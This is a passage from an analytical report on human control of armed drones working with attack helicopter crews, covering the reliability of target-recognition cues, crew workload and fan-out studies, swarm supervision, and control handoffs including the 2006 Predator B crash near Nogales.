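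At the high threshold, most cues are right, but the software misses more than a quarter of the targets. It catches almost all of them at the low threshold, but the gunner then has to check about 42 marked vehicles to find 5 targets.

The share of cues that are right depends just as much on how common targets are. If 100 of the 200 vehicles are targets, the software at its middle setting gives 90 true cues and 5 false ones, so about 95 percent are right. With 50 targets, the figure is about 86 percent. With no targets, the software still marks about 10 vehicles, and every cue is wrong.

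An unmarked vehicle is more likely to be a target when targets are common. About 1 unmarked vehicle in 370 is a target when targets are rare, compared with about 1 in 10 when half the vehicles are targets. A crew facing an armoured column can therefore trust the marks but should worry about targets the software missed. A crew over a busy civilian road has more reason to doubt the marks, and the danger there is greater if the crew accepts wrong marks without checking.

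For the same reason, the share of correct cues on a test range full of targets is a poor guide to the share over a town. Real errors also tend to come in groups, which averages don't show. If the software mistakes one model of farm machine for a rocket launcher, it may mark every such machine in the district.

### How well current software performs

Researchers usually report *precision*, the share of marks that are right, and *recall*, the share of targets found. In the 200-vehicle case, precision is 32 percent and recall is 90 percent. Many researchers also report *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and averages the result over the classes. An mAP of 50 out of 100 does not mean the software finds half the targets. The score also depends on how closely each box fits its object, so a loose box around a tank can count as an error.

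Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, tested a small, fast detector on 1,700 drone images containing more than 4,100 labelled tanks, soldiers, radars and other military objects. With simulated night vision, precision was 71 percent and recall was 66 percent. With mild simulated fog, blur and changes in contrast, precision was 62 percent and recall was 56 percent, so more than a third of the software's detections were wrong and it missed over two-fifths of the objects.

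These figures could overstate how well the detector would work for a crew. The images contain more than two military objects each on average, whereas a crew may search for hours over countryside with none. The researchers also trained a separate version of the detector for each condition, so no version was tested in fog without first being trained on it. The "thermal" images were recoloured ordinary photographs and contained no information about heat.

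Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of real military footage from France and Norway, which no public model could have seen in training. The frames showed tanks and armoured vehicles, some of them partly hidden by trees. On the images taken from the air, the best score was 27 out of 100, after extra training on civilian drone pictures. When objects in those images were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Objects appear this small in images from a scouting aircraft that keeps its distance.

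This is a fair test of off-the-shelf software but probably not of the best military systems. None of the detectors had been trained on military vehicles, and some scored lower because the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a crew. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the best networks often beat people at specific image tasks when new images closely match the training images. They also report that Ukraine's Avengers system can identify 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure shows how much video the software can process, but not how many of the identifications were wrong.

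### Camouflage, decoys, weather and unfamiliar places

An enemy will try to make its vehicles look different from those in the training images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 mAP on similar pictures and 56.8 on pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Branches and foliage lowered the score most, and netting lowered it nearly as much. Multi-spectral covers had less effect, probably because they left the vehicle's outline visible.

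Most of these pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained easy to see, so the software's main difficulty was telling one type of vehicle from another. From the air, camouflage might also prevent it from detecting the vehicle at all. Stein and colleagues used a generative AI model to paint camouflage onto some of the training pictures, which recovered part of the loss and raised the score to 69.9. Developers can prepare software for camouflage this way if they can guess what the enemy will use.

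Recognition software can raise false alarms on decoys as well as miss camouflaged targets. Armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to mislead aerial reconnaissance, as *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) recounts. The US Army now treats deception as a main task for its own uncrewed vehicles, according to Trevithick's *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (2026). Little public data seems to exist on how often current recognition software marks decoys as targets. In principle, though, a good decoy is especially hard to tell from a tank, because its builder has copied the features that the software uses to recognise one. Raising the threshold may not help if the dummy scores as high as a real tank. An enemy can also attack the software more directly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite small stickers that made self-driving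 cars misread stop signs.

Rain, fog and snow make aerial images less clear and lower their contrast, which weakens every kind of vehicle detector (*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, 2026). Weather also makes it harder to recognise the same vehicle in a later picture. Software must do this to keep a cue on one truck as it passes behind trees or from one aircraft's camera to another's. *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions* (2026) compared three methods for this task on two sets of drone images. Both rain and fog made matching worse, and rain did more harm in nearly every test.

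Software can also fail in good weather because it is used somewhere new. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles, most or all of them civilian, in infrared drone images. It had a mean average precision of 63.3 on new images from the collections it had trained on. It scored 50.8 on an unfamiliar collection with a similar view from above, and 25.6 on another unfamiliar collection, where the drones flew at 5 to 20 metres. Most of the training images came from 80 metres or higher, so the difference in height may explain much of the drop.

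When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the new collections to the training data, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Developers can therefore reduce the problem of unfamiliar places, but only after somebody has flown there, recorded images and labelled them. At the start of a war, an army may not have the images it needs most.

All of these conditions can lower sensitivity, and no choice of threshold will restore it. They may also shift the scores. If all vehicles score lower in snow, a threshold that gave few misses in summer will give many in winter.

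### How cues change the search

Cues help people most when the search is hard. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, had 29 US soldiers search simulated infrared scenes for one person with a rifle among unarmed people. The soldiers moved the sensor with realistic hand grips and had 60 seconds for each of 150 scenes. Each scene had no cue, a cue directly above the target, or a cue 1, 3 or 5 degrees to one side.

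At the longest range, soldiers found the target 71 percent of the time without a cue and 99 percent of the time with an exact cue, which also helped them find it about 21 seconds sooner. Crowds made the difference larger, and in the densest of the distant scenes, soldiers without a cue succeeded only 39 percent of the time. In most of the experiment's failures, the soldier ran out of time rather than picking the wrong person. At close range, where the armed person was easy to see, cues saved only about 4 seconds.

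Inexact cues were still much better than none. At the longest range, soldiers took about 8 seconds longer with a cue 5 degrees off than with an exact one, but about 13 seconds less than with no cue. The delay makes sense because the zoomed view was only 2.7 degrees wide, so a soldier who centred it on such a cue would not see the target and would have to search nearby.

This experiment gives strong evidence that cues speed up search, but its conditions favored the cues. Every scene contained exactly one target, and the cue was always for that target. The soldiers therefore had no second target to overlook, and they never followed a cue to a scene with only innocent people in it. In the 200-vehicle case, about two in three cues would lead a crew to such a scene.

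Other research suggests that people do overlook unmarked targets. Earlier experiments, cited in the virtual-reality study of 40 soldiers, found that conspicuous cues can draw attention away from unexpected targets, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. In medicine, computer marks on scans can lead doctors to stop searching too soon, especially when disease is rare. Similarly, a gunner could study a marked truck and miss an unmarked missile launcher a few hundred metres away. The launcher would then be harder to notice than if the software had marked nothing.

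The virtual-reality study tested this risk directly. Each soldier completed 24 trials with a bright box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft glow and 24 with no mark. The software also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians. While judging the approaching figure, the soldiers had to report anyone who appeared in a nearby window. They reported 87.5 percent of these people, and neither kind of mark clearly reduced that rate overall. The one warning sign was that, with the soft glow, soldiers reported 90 percent of the people who appeared at a random time but only 81 percent of those who appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure.

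The result is mildly reassuring, but the task was too predictable to rule out tunnelling. People appeared in the windows on about 80 percent of trials, always in one of four places, and then kept moving. The soldiers therefore knew to look for them, whereas a crew may not know that a second launcher exists. Predictability may also explain why marks did not help the soldiers spot the approaching figure faster, since it too could come from only four places.

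Neither experiment put anyone in a helicopter. *Unmanned aerial system improves situational awareness and mission performance* (Ficken, 2017) describes an Army simulator test that came closer. In it, 16 aviators used a helicopter crew station with aided target recognition to supervise up to three uncrewed aircraft. The Army reported better situational awareness and mission performance, but the station also had new touchscreens and let the aircraft carry out tasks by themselves, so the test can't show how much the cues contributed.

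## Crew workload with one uncrewed aircraft and with several

A cue helps only if the gunner has enough attention left to examine it. Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that current tasks take up, and a crew member with little capacity to spare has to delay a task, do it badly or skip it. Checking the cue is easy to skip because the mission continues without it.

### How researchers measure workload

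Researchers cannot measure workload directly, so they ask the crew and observers about it and record the crew's eye movements and physiological responses.

The US Army has relied mostly on the Bedford scale to measure workload. After a mission, each pilot rates each task from 1 to 10 by how much spare capacity it left. To pick a number, the pilot answers up to three questions: whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether the workload was satisfactory without any loss of spare capacity.

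| Rating | What the pilot is reporting |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Enough spare capacity for any extra task worth doing |
| 4 to 6 | Tolerable workload, but extra tasks get less attention than they should |
| 7 to 9 | Intolerable workload, with very little spare capacity or none |
| 10 | The pilot gave up the task |

The Army required a workload rating no higher than 6, and hoped for 5 or less, for the version of the Apache that became the AH-64E. A 6 means the pilot can give little attention to additional tasks, so a cockpit could meet the requirement and still leave a gunner unable to study a target they were unsure about.

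An average on this scale can hide a task with a high workload. A gunner who rates nine quiet tasks at 2 and one missile engagement at 8 has an average of 2.6, which looks comfortable, but overload would matter most during the engagement.

With the NASA Task Load Index, people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think it went. Researchers combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, but they have not agreed on a score at which overload begins. The separate ratings can show whether a pilot was short of time or only frustrated by a poorly designed menu.

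People fill in both questionnaires from memory and may not know what they missed, so the Army adds observers. *A Method to Assess the Human Factors Characteristics* (Hicks and Durbin, 2013) describes the Army's usual procedure, in which about ten pilots of mixed experience fly a simulator while experienced aviators watch and give their own ratings. The pilots also wear an eye tracker, which records where they look and for how long. It can show whether a gunner looked at a warning, but not whether the gunner understood it. Heart rate and pupil size also change with mental effort, but stress affects heart rate too, and light affects pupil size.

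### Why similar tasks interfere

Multiple resource theory holds that the mind has several partly separate pools of capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and so do speaking and acting with the hands. Psychologists use the theory to explain why most people can listen to the radio while driving but few can read a map.

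This theory suggests that video from an uncrewed aircraft is difficult to add to an Apache gunner's work. The gunner already works mainly by looking at a sensor picture, thinking about positions and moving hand grips, and a second sensor requires more of all three. Giving the uncrewed aircraft orders by voice might interfere less than doing so by touch, although the gunner could not speak to it and listen to a battalion commander at the same time.

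Tasks that use separate senses still conflict, because crew members have to think about what they hear. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, built a computer model of a fighter pilot who commands uncrewed aircraft. The pilot's predicted workload peaked during heavy communication, and Andrews concluded that communication might suffer or be delayed during air combat.

Information meant to help also takes effort to read. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 Army aviators four simultaneous computer tasks, some of which automation could take over. In half the sessions, the display explained what the automation was doing and why. These explanations raised the aviators' workload, made them worse at juggling the tasks and left them with a poorer understanding of the situation than the plainer display did.

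That result weakens the case for keeping crews in control by showing them the software's reasoning. However, it comes from generic desktop tasks. An explanation of why software has labelled a vehicle as a tank might be worth more of a gunner's time than an explanation of why responsibility for a gauge has shifted, but the gunner would still need time to read it.

### Ten Apache pilots and one uncrewed aircraft

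The most detailed public measurements of Apache crews working with an uncrewed aircraft date from July and August 2007. Durbin and Hicks studied ten pilots, with 650 to 3,875 flight hours each, in a simulator of the future AH-64E. The pilots had two days of training, then flew ten missions escorting an air assault over simulated Afghan terrain. They could watch the uncrewed aircraft's video, control its sensor or control the whole aircraft. An operator at a separate workstation flew it when the pilots did not.

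| Measure | Gunner | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's own Bedford rating | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crew's estimate for a similar mission without the uncrewed aircraft | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Observers' Bedford rating | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Time spent looking outside | 6% | About 75% |

The gunners reported slightly less workload with a second aircraft to manage than without one. They said the extra sensor added tasks, but that its steep view from above made targets easier to find and working from farther away gave them more time. Their average rating for detecting targets was 2, compared with an estimated 4 without the uncrewed aircraft.

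The difference in the gunners' overall ratings was statistically significant, but the pilots estimated the ratings for missions without the uncrewed aircraft from experience, whereas they had just flown the missions with it. Durbin and Hicks ran only one mission without it.

The observers' ratings are harder to reconcile with the gunners' own. The observers were two senior Apache aviators, each with more than 3,000 flight hours, who watched every display and knew where all the friendly and enemy forces were. Their rating of 4.9 means that the gunner could not give extra tasks the attention they deserved. Durbin and Hicks suggest that observers with more information notice mistakes that crews do not. The observers may also have overrated the workload, since they could see demands that the gunner never had to think about. But a gunner who has forgotten a task may well feel he has spare capacity,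 so the observers' rating is probably the safer guide for judging human control.

#### Where the gunners looked

During these missions, the gunners spent 49 percent of their time looking at the display with the uncrewed aircraft's video, 19 percent at the tactical map, 14 percent at the display for the helicopter's own sensor and 6 percent out of the window. They also glanced briefly at a keyboard, a paper map and other things.

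In the one mission without the uncrewed aircraft, the gunner still looked mostly inside the cockpit, spending only 2 percent of the time looking outside and 78 percent on the helicopter's own sensor display. A single mission is weak evidence, but Hicks and Durbin list similar figures from other attack and scout helicopter simulators, where the crew member who was not flying looked outside 3 to 7 percent of the time. The uncrewed aircraft changed which picture the gunner watched, from that of a sensor on the gunner's own helicopter to that of a sensor elsewhere, with a different view of the same ground.

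#### What the crews dropped

Gunners sometimes missed radio calls or let the helicopter's own sensor drift until it reached the limit of its movement. Some asked for control of the uncrewed aircraft, received permission, and were then too busy to take it. At least one gunner unintentionally failed to take control, believing he was guiding the aircraft when he controlled only its sensor.

The observers also recorded a gunner who at first checked the weapons page before each shot, but later in the mission decided the check was unnecessary and stopped. He may have been right about that page, but his decision shows how a crew member can drop a safeguard during a busy mission without being ordered to.

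The most serious errors involved missiles. When an uncrewed aircraft marks a target with its laser for a helicopter's Hellfire missile, the missile works properly only if the helicopter, the uncrewed aircraft and the target are within certain angles and distances of one another. Crews fired several missiles outside those limits, including the sixth, seventh and eighth in one mission. An observer also noted a Hellfire shot with the friendly assault force farther along the line of fire. Some crews flew within a kilometre of enemies they should have attacked from a distance, and one flew over its targets and came under fire.

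Durbin and Hicks blame inexperience and poor display symbols, which made it hard for crews to work out where their helicopter was in relation to the other aircraft and the target. Multiple resource theory suggests this was also hard because the gunner had to solve a spatial problem while doing two other spatial tasks. Practice would probably help, since one gunner said after his fourth flight that using the extra sensor was becoming much easier.

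Despite all this, the observers rated all ten missions as successful. They defined success as completing most of the objectives without crashing or being shot down, so a missile fired outside its limits did not count against the crew.

#### What a study of this size can show

A study of ten pilots can reveal that a problem exists. If even one gunner mistakes sensor control for control of the aircraft, the cockpit allows that error. But ten pilots are too few to show how often such problems would occur in service, or to rule out rare, disastrous failures. If each mission had a 10 percent chance of failing, ten missions in a row would still succeed about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

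Simulators can make workload look lower or higher than it would be in flight. The pilots knew that a crash could not kill them, which lowers stress, but they were also new to the equipment, which raises effort. The equipment also dated from 2007. A present-day launched effect flies its own route and may search with its own software, so a gunner would spend less time on menus and hand grips.

Yet the crews of 2007 could get help from the uncrewed aircraft's operator, which a launched-effect crew may not have. An observer praised a gunner who, when busy, gave up control of the sensor, went back to watching video, and asked the operator to search the route. Software might now do that search, but it might not be able to tell the gunner what people beside a truck were doing a minute earlier.

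### Crews that only received video

Giving the crew less control does not automatically reduce their workload. Hicks and Durbin report an average workload rating of 3.3 for Apache gunners in another simulator study, who could receive video from an uncrewed aircraft but not control it, using equipment that was not integrated into the cockpit. Crews who could control the aircraft averaged 2.6, though the two groups flew different missions. A convenient display may matter more to the gunner than the level of interoperability.

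Durbin, Hicks and Morris (2014), in *Human Factors Engineering #3 Crewstation Assessment for the OH-58F Helicopter*, tested six pilots in July 2012 in a simulator of an upgraded Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter. The crews flew nine missions. They watched video from an uncrewed aircraft while someone else flew it and moved its camera.

The crews rated the added task as easy, with copilots giving it 3.0 on the Bedford workload scale. Durbin and colleagues concluded that it did not appear to increase workload significantly. This was the third assessment of the cockpit and the first to include an uncrewed aircraft, so the earlier ones offer a rough comparison. The copilots' own overall rating rose slightly, from 3.38 to 3.44, while the observers' rating of the copilots rose from 3.46 to 4.48.

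The software and the missions, among other things, also changed between the assessments, so the uncrewed aircraft may not explain the rise. But as in the Apache study, observers saw a strain that the copilots did not report. The observers said that some crews fixated on their own sensor's picture and on maps, and that inexperience with the uncrewed aircraft was one of the things that reduced crews' situation awareness.

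The copilots looked outside only 4 percent of the time, which Durbin and colleagues thought was probably too little to help the pilot avoid obstacles and navigate close to the ground. The pilot sometimes helped the copilot with the displays, which left both of them looking inside.

### SCORCH and three uncrewed aircraft

Steering three aircraft with hand grips is too much to expect of a gunner, so the Army's SCORCH project, which ran from 2013 to 2018, replaced steering with delegation. A crew member assigned a task to one or more aircraft, the software carried it out, and the system alerted the crew member when they needed to make a decision. The Army simulator test of 16 aviators that Ficken described was part of this project.

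According to Ficken, crews completed tasks faster without an increase in workload, but the Army's announcement includes no ratings to support this. One aviator said that in quieter moments he could "think ahead to the next phases of the mission" and commit aircraft to them. Delegating tasks this way helps by moving some of the work out of the busiest minutes.

In *Removing the bottleneck*, Alicia, Taylor and colleagues (2018) started from the view that managing several aircraft the way an AH-64E gunner manages one would overload the gunner. After a first round of tests, they improved the delegation and added an aid that tracked the gunner's gaze and gave feedback on where attention was going.

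The researchers concluded that one crew member can manage "at least three" uncrewed aircraft during complex missions. Delegation made the aviators more efficient at some mission tasks but not all. Three was the largest number the system was built to handle, so the experiment did not find the point at which a gunner would fail.

Andrews calculated the same number using a model in which a fighter pilot could command up to three uncrewed aircraft while flying a fourth aircraft and fighting four enemies. The workload was acceptable provided that the uncrewed aircraft did much of the fighting. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the earlier figure came from a simulator built for three aircraft and Andrews's came from assumptions about how long each task takes and how demanding it is.

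### Keeping track of several aircraft

A crew could have a manageable workload and still lose track of which aircraft is where. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) tested this with five military helicopter pilots in a simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. The pilots gave orders to uncrewed aircraft named after colours, starting with one aircraft and ending with seven. They were occasionally told to look at a particular aircraft on the map, and an eye tracker measured how long they took to find it.

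| Aircraft under control | Median time to find the right one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 seconds |
| 3 | 0.80 seconds |
| 4 | 0.54 seconds |
| 6 | 0.75 seconds |
| 7 | 0.67 seconds |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that awareness appeared to decline once a pilot had more than two aircraft, although they had expected pilots to follow five to seven. Their data support this only weakly. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots were almost as fast with four aircraft as with two. Each pilot also received the extra aircraft gradually, so practice could have hidden some of the difficulty, and the pilots were not flying at the same time.

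The pilots' mistakes are more informative than the times. When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong aircraft, especially one they had used recently. On a map, they can correct this in a fraction of a second. If the same confusion affected an order, a gunner might send an armed aircraft to look at a village and leave the scout circling over a tank.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise. It depends on **interaction time**, which is how long a vehicle needs the person's attention, and **neglect time**, which is how long it can then work alone before it needs attention again.

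Each vehicle goes through a cycle that lasts as long as the two times together, and the person is busy with it only during the interaction time. A person with *N* vehicles therefore has to fit *N* interactions into one cycle:

*N* × interaction time ≤ neglect time + interaction time

Dividing by the interaction time gives the largest possible *N*:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

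If an aircraft can operate for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, fan-out is (60 + 20) / 20 = 4. While the gunner attends to one aircraft, the other three operate without attention.

A gunner also has to defend the helicopter, answer radios and help the pilot. If those duties take half the gunner's time, only 40 of the 80 seconds remain, and fan-out falls to 2. This is the main reason to be careful with results from operators who had no other duties, such as the soldier on the ground who controlled three weapons in Morocco.

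Remembering what an aircraft was doing also takes time. If the gunner needs 10 seconds to catch up before each 20-second interaction, the interaction takes 30 seconds in total. Fan-out is then 90 / 30 = 3 without other duties, and 1.5 with them.

#### Queues

The formula assumes that the aircraft politely take turns. Real aircraft ask for attention when they find something or get into trouble, so one may call while the gunner is busy with another. Suppose that the average times are still 60 and 20 seconds, but that both vary at random and the gunner has no other duties. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

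| Aircraft | Share of time the gunner is busy | Average wait before an aircraft gets attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | None |
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds |

With four aircraft, the gunner is free about a fifth of the time, but requests still wait 21 seconds on average. A truck moving at 60 kilometres per hour covers 350 metres in that time. The gunner's free time between requests doesn't shorten the wait when three arrive together.

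This table is still too optimistic because it treats the requests as unrelated, when in combat one event can affect every aircraft. If a missile battery switches on its radar and all four aircraft report it at once, the last one waits a minute while the gunner spends 20 seconds on each of the others. The helicopter may also have to evade the battery, so the gunner's other duties could peak in the same minute. In the 2007 simulator, pilots gave evasive manoeuvres an average rating of 5, the highest of any task.

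Waiting may also change the quality of decisions. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment in which pilots solving airline-style decision problems under time pressure decided faster, used less of the available information and made more mistakes. In another, people who had to redirect missiles quickly often chose an adequate missile over a better one.

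#### What fan-out leaves out

Estimates of how many vehicles a person can control vary widely. Chen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people supervised up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers could handle well in other research. Other researchers found much lower limits for uncrewed aircraft. Much of the difference comes from how much manual control each vehicle needs, that is, from its neglect time and interaction time.

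Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time. If software prepares each decision so that the gunner needs only 5 seconds to approve it, fan-out in the example rises from 4 to 65 / 5 = 13. The formula does not measure how carefully the gunner checks a target, so a reflexive tap on "approve" gives a higher fan-out than a careful check.

Fan-out is therefore useful for spotting plans that cannot work. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a target properly and the plan allows 5, the operator will have to skip something. But a high fan-out does not mean the operator is supervising well.

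### Swarms as single units

One person can also manage more aircraft by commanding them in groups. In a fighter simulator at the same university in Munich, eight German Air Force pilots flew six missions each around 2020. One mission, to find an urgent target, had two versions. In the first, the pilots commanded a few uncrewed jets. In the second, they also had a swarm of about ten small aircraft, which organised its own search and appeared to the pilot as a single team member.

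The swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft, but the average NASA Task Load Index score was 36.5 both with and without it. The swarm searched almost all of the area in 45 seconds, while a single uncrewed jet took 225 seconds. The pilots' effort evidently depended on how many units they had to command, with ten aircraft under one order counting as a single unit.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the supervision of uncrewed vehicles on a much larger scale in its OFFSET programme. In the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in 2021, one commander with a virtual-reality display supervised more than 100 small ground and air vehicles in a mock town. Researchers estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The estimate often passed their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete the missions.

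So one person can direct 100 vehicles, if directing means giving orders to groups and following their progress. Spending an average of 20 seconds on each vehicle would take more than half an hour, so the commander can't have given every vehicle that much attention. The commander also didn't have a helicopter to fly or defend. If several aircraft in an armed swarm found possible targets at once, somebody would have to examine each target separately, and grouping the aircraft would no longer save time.

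### Too little to do

Low workload is also dangerous, because people become bored and their attention lapses when automation leaves them too little to do. This condition is known as **underload**, and Vogl and colleagues trace research on it back to 1980. An underloaded gunner may have spare capacity to check a target but may no longer be following events closely enough to know what to check.

Workload ratings do not identify underload well. A score of 30 out of 100 could come from a pilot who is handling the work easily and planning the next move, or from one who has stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask what the pilot knew about the situation.

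The Munich researchers did ask, after missions in which the pilots had to clear a path through enemy air defences. In one setup, a pilot could assign an area to the uncrewed jets, which then chose and attacked missile sites there on their own. This is close to version C of the earlier example. In the other setup, the jets had less autonomy, and the pilot also had a swarm of decoys that provoked the air defences into revealing themselves.

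The pilots' workload was lower when the jets chose their own targets, with an average score of 41.8 compared with 49.0 in the other version. No pilot reported feeling overwhelmed in any mission, and the pilots trusted the uncrewed aircraft enough to monitor them very little. But afterwards, three-quarters of the pilots could not give the number and type of missile systems they had encountered while the jets were choosing targets.

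A score of 41.8 is not especially low, so these pilots may not have been short of work. They were busy with other things and had stopped following the attacks. If one of the jets had picked the wrong target, most pilots would have had to find out what was in the area before judging whether to intervene.

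## Passing control between people and machines

A control handoff transfers authority over a vehicle, sensor or decision from one person or machine to another. The transfer can be instant, but the recipient may need much longer to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, ranks handoffs among the most mentally demanding events in that work.

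### From one operator to another

When a ground operator gives an Apache gunner control of an uncrewed aircraft, the operator has to tell the gunner where the aircraft is and where it is heading, how much fuel it has, what its camera is pointed at, whether its weapons are armed, and what it will do if the link fails. The gunner then sets the cockpit controls to match, takes control, and gives a small command to check that the aircraft responds. Until the aircraft responds, the operator should stay ready to take back control. A gunner may also get permission and then be too busy to take control, as some were in the 2007 simulator study.

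#### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved control from one console to another in the same ground station. The aircraft had been patrolling the Mexican border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events almost to the second in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

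The pilot normally flew from console 1, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from console 2. The consoles looked almost identical, and each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
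| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The lever on the camera console (console 2) was usually in the middle position. If flight control was switched to this console, the lever would stop the engine unless someone had first moved it forward.

Console 1 froze shortly after the pilot began a shift at 3 a.m. The checklist required him to match the levers before switching, with a pilot in each seat, and Customs procedures called for the station's technician to act as the second pilot. The pilot did not use the checklist and later said he had been in a hurry. The agent got up and left, the pilot moved to console 2, and at 3:32:57 he switched control with the lever still in the middle.

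An engine-failure warning appeared four seconds later, but on a lower screen that could show several other highlighted warnings at once. The pilot's main display did not show engine data, which a camera operator does not need. An alarm also sounded, but the station used one tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height, and he suspected that console 2 had frozen as well.

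Console 2 was working. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the head of the border agency, concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. Instead, the crew shut off the ground station's data link to start the aircraft's automatic lost-link routine, which depended on a running engine. The aircraft kept descending until it fell below radio line of sight, and nobody could regain contact. An instructor came from another building and said the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then it was too late.

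The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom the pilot needed beside him to fly this aircraft. He had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the Predator A, which has no condition lever. His training record showed that he had not completed the unit on in-flight handovers.

The equipment was at least as much to blame. A log in the station recorded 16 console freezes since December 2005, including two just before this flight took off, and the operators had come to accept them as routine. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had shut down in the same way, although that crew restarted it. Since two crews made the same mistake on the same controls, better discipline alone is unlikely to prevent it. A design change proposed after the crash would block the switch whenever the levers' positions didn't match, but in October 2007 the NTSB was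 still waiting for the details it needed to assess the proposal.

Launched effects take waypoints or tasks instead of direct engine commands, so a gunner is unlikely to repeat this exact error. Two control stations could still hold different settings for the sensor, the lost-link route or the area in which the aircraft may attack. Software can compare those settings and block the handoff until they match, but it can't check whether the two operators have the same understanding of the situation. If the departing operator sees refugees climb into a truck and forgets to mention it, the gunner won't know they are there, even though every setting matches.

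#### Lending aircraft to other units

In some handoffs, the original operator keeps overall authority and lends the aircraft to other users. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, studied a helicopter crew that had three uncrewed aircraft and received requests for them from ground users, such as convoys. For each request, the crew had to choose which aircraft to send and which of its own tasks could wait.

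Ten military helicopter pilots flew six simulated missions of 10 to 15 minutes each. In some missions they fitted the requests into the plan by hand. In others, software offered several workable plans, or proposed a single plan that they could accept or change. At an unannounced moment in each mission, the simulator froze and the pilots marked on an empty map where they thought the three aircraft were. They also drew an area around each mark to show how unsure they were.

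| Average result | By hand | Several plans offered | One plan proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Time to deal with a request | 25 seconds | 18 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Error in the marked positions (by hand = 100) | 100 | 97 | 125 |
| Area of uncertainty (by hand = 100) | 100 | 79 | 130 |

With one proposed plan, the pilots worked faster and felt less busy, but they had a poorer idea of where their aircraft were. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a decision better when they work through it themselves. The wider areas of uncertainty indicate that the pilots sensed the loss, which is somewhat reassuring because pilots who know they have lost track can look at the map.

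The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Roth and Schulte write that their results are not statistically significant, but later call some of the differences significant. The screen layout may also account for part of the time saved, because planning by hand meant pressing buttons that were farther apart. If the pattern is real, the middle column is the most useful for designers. Choosing among several plans was almost as fast as accepting one and did not reduce the pilots' awareness. It did take some effort, because they kept switching between the plans to compare them.

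### From the crew to the automation

A crew hands work to automation by delegating a task, as the crews in the SCORCH project did. The order has to cover everything the pilot would otherwise have decided along the way, including where to look and for how long, what to report, when to ask for help and what the aircraft must not do. For example, if the gunner wants to know whether anyone could ambush the helicopter from the trees beside a road, but the order is only "reconnoitre the road", the aircraft may film just the road surface and report that the task is complete.

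Delegation can also fail through **mode error**, in which a system behaves unexpectedly because its operator is mistaken about which mode it is in. For example, a gunner might send an aircraft to watch a vehicle without realising that its current mode also lets it attack.

The method of giving orders matters too. In *Comparison of Delegation Methods for Task-Based UAV Guidance* (Dudek and Schulte, 2023), ten people delegated tasks in a fighter-jet simulator. On average, they were fastest with a touchscreen, followed by voice, and they made similar numbers of errors with every method. But when they could choose, they mostly used voice. They may have cared less about speed than about keeping their eyes and hands free, which would fit multiple resource theory.

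#### An assistant that takes over as a last resort

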